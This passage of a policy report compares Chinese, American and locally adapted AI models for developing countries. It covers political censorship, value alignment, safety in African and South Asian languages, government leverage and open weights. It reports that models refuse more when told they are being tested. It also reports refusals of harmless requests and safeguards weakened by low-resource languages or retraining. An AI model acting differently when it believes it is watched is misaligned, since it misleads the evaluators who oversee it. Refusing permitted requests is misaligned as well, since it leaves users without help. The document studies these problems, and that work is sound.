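The US or Chinese government can influence decisions in the first two columns by giving orders to its own companies. In the last column, decisions are made within the country, but it still has to settle who makes them. Singh and Sengupta point out that India's central government runs the AI programme, while questions of culture and language are often the states' responsibility. A model that follows the central government's idea of acceptable speech may suit Tamil Nadu no better than one that follows California's.

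### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American ones do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 such questions to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused from 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 3%.

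Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when an answer is wrong. Pan and Xu also counted completely wrong answers, which made up about 22% of DeepSeek's and 6–10% of the American models'. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The gap between the Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming of the four Chinese models, came out before China's 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, though one model is weak evidence.

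People in Nairobi are more likely to ask a chatbot for help with politics at home than about Chinese dissidents, and two experiments bear on such requests. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

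| Share of requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when asked about the same petition in Chinese cities. The Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests that only expressed a view (60% versus 33%). They also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government.

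Liu and colleagues did not test African or South Asian settings. But the Chinese models treated the foreign democracy and the invented country almost alike, so they would probably refuse about a quarter of these requests if the cities were Nairobi and Mombasa. The American models would refuse almost none. The difference between the two groups was less clear on openly harmful requests, where the Chinese models' extra caution about politics was no larger than chance could produce with only eight models.

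In April 2026 a CEIAS researcher asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, India and Brazil, and also about Taiwan. Claude scored how far each answer shifted from its subject to China. Excluding answers about Taiwan, roughly one in ten of the English answers replaced a substantial part of its subject with Chinese content, and most of these hardly mentioned the country in question. When asked how Australia sees the international order, Kimi gave one sentence about Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

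This behaviour depended on the topic, whichever country the question was about. Questions about cuisine, geography and education did not trigger it, while questions about political opposition triggered it 69% of the time in Kimi and 19% in DeepSeek. Over the ten most sensitive topics, the rate in English was 41% for Kimi, 35% for DeepSeek, about 14% for Alibaba's Qwen and 8% for Zhipu's GLM-5. A school system buying a Chinese model for its history classes could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing carefully. GLM-5's rate was 62% in Mandarin, however, so the school system should test a model in the language its pupils use.

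CEIAS asked each question once and reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts that may add their own instructions. The results show what an OpenRouter user would see, and a copy of a model running in Nairobi could behave differently. Liu and colleagues also distinguish restrictions in a host's software, which stay with that host, from restrictions in the weights, which are copied with the model.

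### Whose values the models express

Chinese and American models are much more alike on moral questions. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten models from each country. The first has 36 statements about values such as loyalty and fairness. The second, from the World Values Survey, asks whether 19 actions, including divorce and euthanasia, can ever be justified. Each model answered 20 times in every condition, and the researchers compared the answers with those of about 1,000 people on the first questionnaire and 5,000 on the second, about half of them Chinese and the rest American.

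All 20 models answered more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey items, Chinese models leaned slightly less that way, but the effect of a model's origin was a tenth the size of the overall lean. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, reduced the lean a little. Five models, three American and two Chinese, always refused to rate some actions, including abortion. If a helpline's model also refused, a woman asking about ending her pregnancy might get no answer, whichever country the model came from.

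Other researchers reached a different result. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models on statements from real debates and found that each group reflected the values of the country where it was built. The two studies used different models and kinds of question, and a model might give typically American ratings of divorce while still favouring a Chinese official's view of the role of the state.

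Both studies suggest that switching languages does little to bring a model closer to its user. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that prompts in the user's own language made Claude's answers more collectivist but Gemini's more individualist, so a Kenyan who writes in Swahili can't assume that the answers will better reflect Kenyan values.

Haslett and the debate researchers compared the models only with Americans and Chinese. The World Values Survey also covers Kenya and Nigeria, so a university in either country could repeat Haslett's test cheaply with its own population. It would need to decide whose answers count, because values follow national borders only loosely. On the first questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people.

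### What remains after local adaptation

Local engineers who have a model's weights can stop it from refusing questions more easily than they can change the content of its answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes the censorship in DeepSeek's R1, the best-studied case, partly to training and partly to filters that the host adds. Independent groups retrained R1 to answer questions it used to refuse, and it kept most of its other abilities. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that R1's political refusals persist across languages and pass to smaller models trained on its answers. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that versions altered to stop refusing still gave slanted answers about Taiwan. A ministry that adapts a Chinese model to Swahili should therefore expect some of the model's political slant to remain, and the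 same applies to Llama's American slant.

Models trained or adapted in a country don't necessarily know that country better than foreign models do. Chae and colleagues collected between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions for each of six languages from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. On the Thai questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 73%, 27 points more than Typhoon, a Thai model built on Llama 3. On the Korean questions, it beat Naver's HyperClovaX by 16 points. The Chinese model, Qwen2, was the only national model to score highest on the questions in its own language. GPT-4o is much larger than Typhoon, which probably explains a good part of the gap. Chae and colleagues were more worried about safety, because the makers of some of the national models had documented no safety measures.

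There is some evidence that building models at home helps. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared how well models answer questions about local culture in the local language and in English. English worked as well or better for most languages, including Arabic on average. But models built in the United Arab Emirates did markedly better in Arabic than in English, and Chinese models did markedly better in Chinese. Building models at home may therefore help a country with one main language more than it helps Nigeria, which has hundreds.

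### Safety and accuracy in African and South Asian languages

Most models become less safe when users write in a language other than English. *LSR* (2026) gave models the same harmful requests in English and in four West African languages, and refusals fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in the other languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that two Llama models and Aya 101, which was trained partly on Yoruba, never refused a Yoruba prompt.

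These numbers are hard to interpret because a model that barely understands a request can't help with it either. High refusal rates can be misleading for the same reason. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model that appeared to refuse all 500 harmful requests in Hausa, which would earn it a perfect safety score if only refusals were counted. But 96% of those refusals were of low quality, often failing to engage with the message at all, and the model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless requests.

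*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), the most careful test so far, also scores fluency. It covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. For each language, an AI model drafted local situations and wrote two harmless and two harmful requests per situation. Three native speakers from the relevant country checked the situations and labelled the requests, and reviewers corrected the machine translations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then graded several models' responses from 0 to 100.

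| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI, hosted) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B (open, adapted for Africa) | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

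An OpenAI model graded the top-ranked model, which is also from OpenAI, and this may have inflated its score. The researchers checked a sample of the grades by hand, and the gap is too wide for biased grading to explain all of it. Nigeria built N-ATLAS on a Llama the same size as the last one in the table. That Llama scored 8 for language, which shows how much of the work was teaching the model to write Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The adapted model matches Google's on African-language quality at less than a third of the size, so adaptation works, but it doesn't close the gap with the best hosted model.

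A ministry choosing among the models in the table would have the least control over the one that is safest for its citizens and most fluent in their languages.

South Asian results are more mixed. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that several well-known models gave fewer safe answers in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and that some refused harmless questions in Tamil, Odia and Bengali. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested refusals of harmful requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, refused 77–82% depending on the language, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused 65–81%. The two models were almost level in English, but Sarvam-M was more consistent across languages.

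Models can also be less accurate in African languages, and larger models don't necessarily close the gap. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested Qwen models of increasing size. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in African languages. Translating the questions into English first raised smaller models' accuracy by about nine points, but it adds another system, often a foreign one.

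The best models can perform about as well in other languages as in English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four leading models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English, and no model's scores differed by more than 2.5 points between the two. Persian has far more text online than Yoruba, though, and exam questions are a narrow test. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 came close to its English results in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic, but only at sorting texts by topic.

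Swahili, the language PROMPTS uses, is among the better-served languages. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested 121 models with 135 questions about the Swahili that young children need when learning to read. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 96% right, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 80% and Zhipu's GLM-4.6V 59%. A teacher could probably rely on Gemini 3 Flash and should avoid GLM-4.6V, but a school couldn't tell this from the models' English scores.

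Filters are the easiest safety control for a poorer country to run itself. Azime and colleagues trained one with 270 million weights, small enough for an ordinary server, that is competitive with Google's nine-billion-weight ShieldGemma at spotting harmful requests in African languages. The filters in *IndicGuard* (2026) classified users' messages correctly 84–85% of the time in ten Indian languages, compared with 86% in English. A ministry can put such a filter in front of its own model or a hosted foreign one. The ministry can then block more than the developer does, but it can't get answers to questions that the developer's model refuses.

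### How governments have tried to gain a say

The quietest way for a government to influence how a model behaves is to negotiate with its developer. A government that buys a national version of ChatGPT gains influence over the operator's instructions and perhaps some of the filters and post-training, while OpenAI keeps the right to update the model. Under OpenAI's public rulebook, the Model Spec, local versions can't override its higher-ranking rules except to comply with the law. That exception gives a parliament more leverage than a negotiator, at least where OpenAI would rather comply with a country's laws than leave its market.

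Some governments block AI services whose behaviour they object to. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users made it produce sexualised images of real people. xAI restricted the feature within days, and both countries had restored access by early February. British and European regulators were also pressing xAI at the time, so the blocks were not the only pressure on the company. Blocking is also used for other purposes, as when a Turkish court in July 2025 ordered a ban on Grok posts that insulted President Erdoğan. Blocking works only on hosted services, because regulators can't block a model that someone has already downloaded to a laptop.

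Several Latin American countries are writing AI laws instead, usually along the lines of the European Union's, which set stricter duties for riskier uses. Digital Watch reports that Peru updated its AI law in 2025, El Salvador passed one that year, and Brazil and Chile have been considering bills. Lawyers warn that the required testing, documentation and incident reports could overwhelm small companies and the regulators themselves. Such laws bind a clinic in Lima more easily than a developer in California, but the clinic can refuse to buy from a developer that won't supply the required documents.

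China has a lot of control over how AI models behave because companies need its permission to operate. Few other middle-income countries have that much power over foreign developers, but any of them could require models to pass a test like China's before the government buys them. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could write 2,000 questions in Swahili, including some on abortion law, and buy only models that answer at least 90% acceptably. A government could also use such a test to make models stay silent about the opposition, so who writes the questions and whether the public can read them matter as much as the pass mark.

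Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of government AI institutes. Membership gives it access to other countries' testing methods, but doesn't oblige any developer to show Kenya a model before release. In June, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its models because the government could keep them offline.

A new institute would also have to test models without revealing that it is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* compared how four models handled harmful requests when the prompt suggested ordinary use and when it said this was a test. In all 24 combinations of model and language, the models refused more often when told they were being tested. Qwen3-32B refused 64% of harmful requests in Kannada when the prompt suggested ordinary use and 89% when it announced a test. An institute that relied on the second figure would badly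 overrate the model's safety.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* recommends that Nigeria require safety tests in local languages before deployment, and that testers always report how well the model understood the question. These tests needn't be expensive, since AfriGuard's method takes a few native speakers per language and its data is public. The African members of a regional bloc could therefore divide the languages among themselves.

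*On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* (Anthony, 2025) proposes a broader form of pooling, in which neighbours share data and negotiate with suppliers together. It also advises governments to pick the one link where foreign control does the most harm. Singapore decided that its problem was models that served English speakers better than speakers of Southeast Asian languages, so it invested in data and in people who could train a model, and accepted using data centres abroad. A country with Rwanda's budget could not match Singapore's spending of more than $50 million, but it could start with a filter and a test in Kinyarwanda.

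### Control by a few suppliers or by many users

The provider of a hosted model can correct it for every user at once, which is a major safety advantage. When Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter and applied it worldwide. Nobody can do this for downloaded weights. If someone finds that a popular open model gives dangerous advice in Hausa, each hospital that runs it has to learn of the problem and install a fix. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

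When a model has a single point of control, whoever commands it can use that control for any purpose. The control that let Anthropic fix Fable 5 was also used to withdraw it from every user for 19 days. Digital Watch describes how hard it is to set a standard for such withdrawals. If officials need too little evidence, nobody can make plans that depend on a frontier model, and if they need too much, a dangerous one stays in use. Only Washington and Beijing are in a position to set the standard, which is an additional problem for users in poorer countries.

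Gomes argues that keeping model weights closed provides less safety than it seems to. If governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, he expects the risk to move to places where officials can see less of it, such as unapproved tools and providers that no Western regulator supervises.

His evidence for this is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. The smuggling shows that people evade controls on chips, and the survey shows that staff get around office bans, probably mostly by using hosted chatbots. Neither compares conditions before and after a restriction on open weights, because no major government has yet imposed a strict one.

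The events of 2026 are a better test, and the evidence from them is mixed. The June order supports Gomes's view. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a freely downloadable Chinese model, could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed the US government, so the order did little to keep that ability from anyone determined to have it. The case of Mythos Preview is evidence against Gomes's view. Anthropic withheld the model from the public in April, and the first report of an open model with comparable hacking ability came in September. Restriction therefore delayed wide access by about five months, during which defenders could repair their software.

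Restricting a model moves risk elsewhere only if people can switch to a substitute. Dozens of substitutes exist for a model that answers questions about diet, so restricting it would mainly hurt clinics like the ones PROMPTS works with. The few most capable models may have no substitute for a while. Restricting them would then delay the risk, which has some value even in Accra, whose banks are targets too. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, so his position is closer to his opponents' than the word "paradox" suggests.

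He also notes that customers who pay a provider to retrain a closed model can weaken its safeguards too. But the provider can monitor those customers and close their accounts, which a publisher of open weights cannot do.

Gomes proposes leaving the weights open and putting the controls into chips. New chips would keep a record of large training runs, regularly prove that they were following agreed rules, and run more slowly if they missed a check. An international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites would oversee the rules.

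This could make matters worse for poorer countries. If American sales stopped, India could keep using the chips it has already installed, but chips that need regular permission to run might stop working. Owning such chips would then have the same problem as hosted access. Gomes recognizes this danger and proposes that no single government or company should be able to slow a chip down alone, and that bodies such as the African Union should do the checking in their regions. The US government would have to give up sole control over technology that American companies design, and it has shown no interest in doing so. Older chips without these controls would also stay in use for years.

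One part of Gomes's scheme, which needs no new hardware or treaty, would make companies that deploy a modified model legally liable for the harm it causes. A Kenyan court can't recall an open model from the internet, but it can fine a Kenyan company that removes the safeguards and sells the result to the public. Liability would cover the clinics, banks and schools through which most people will use AI, though it would do little to stop a criminal who works alone.
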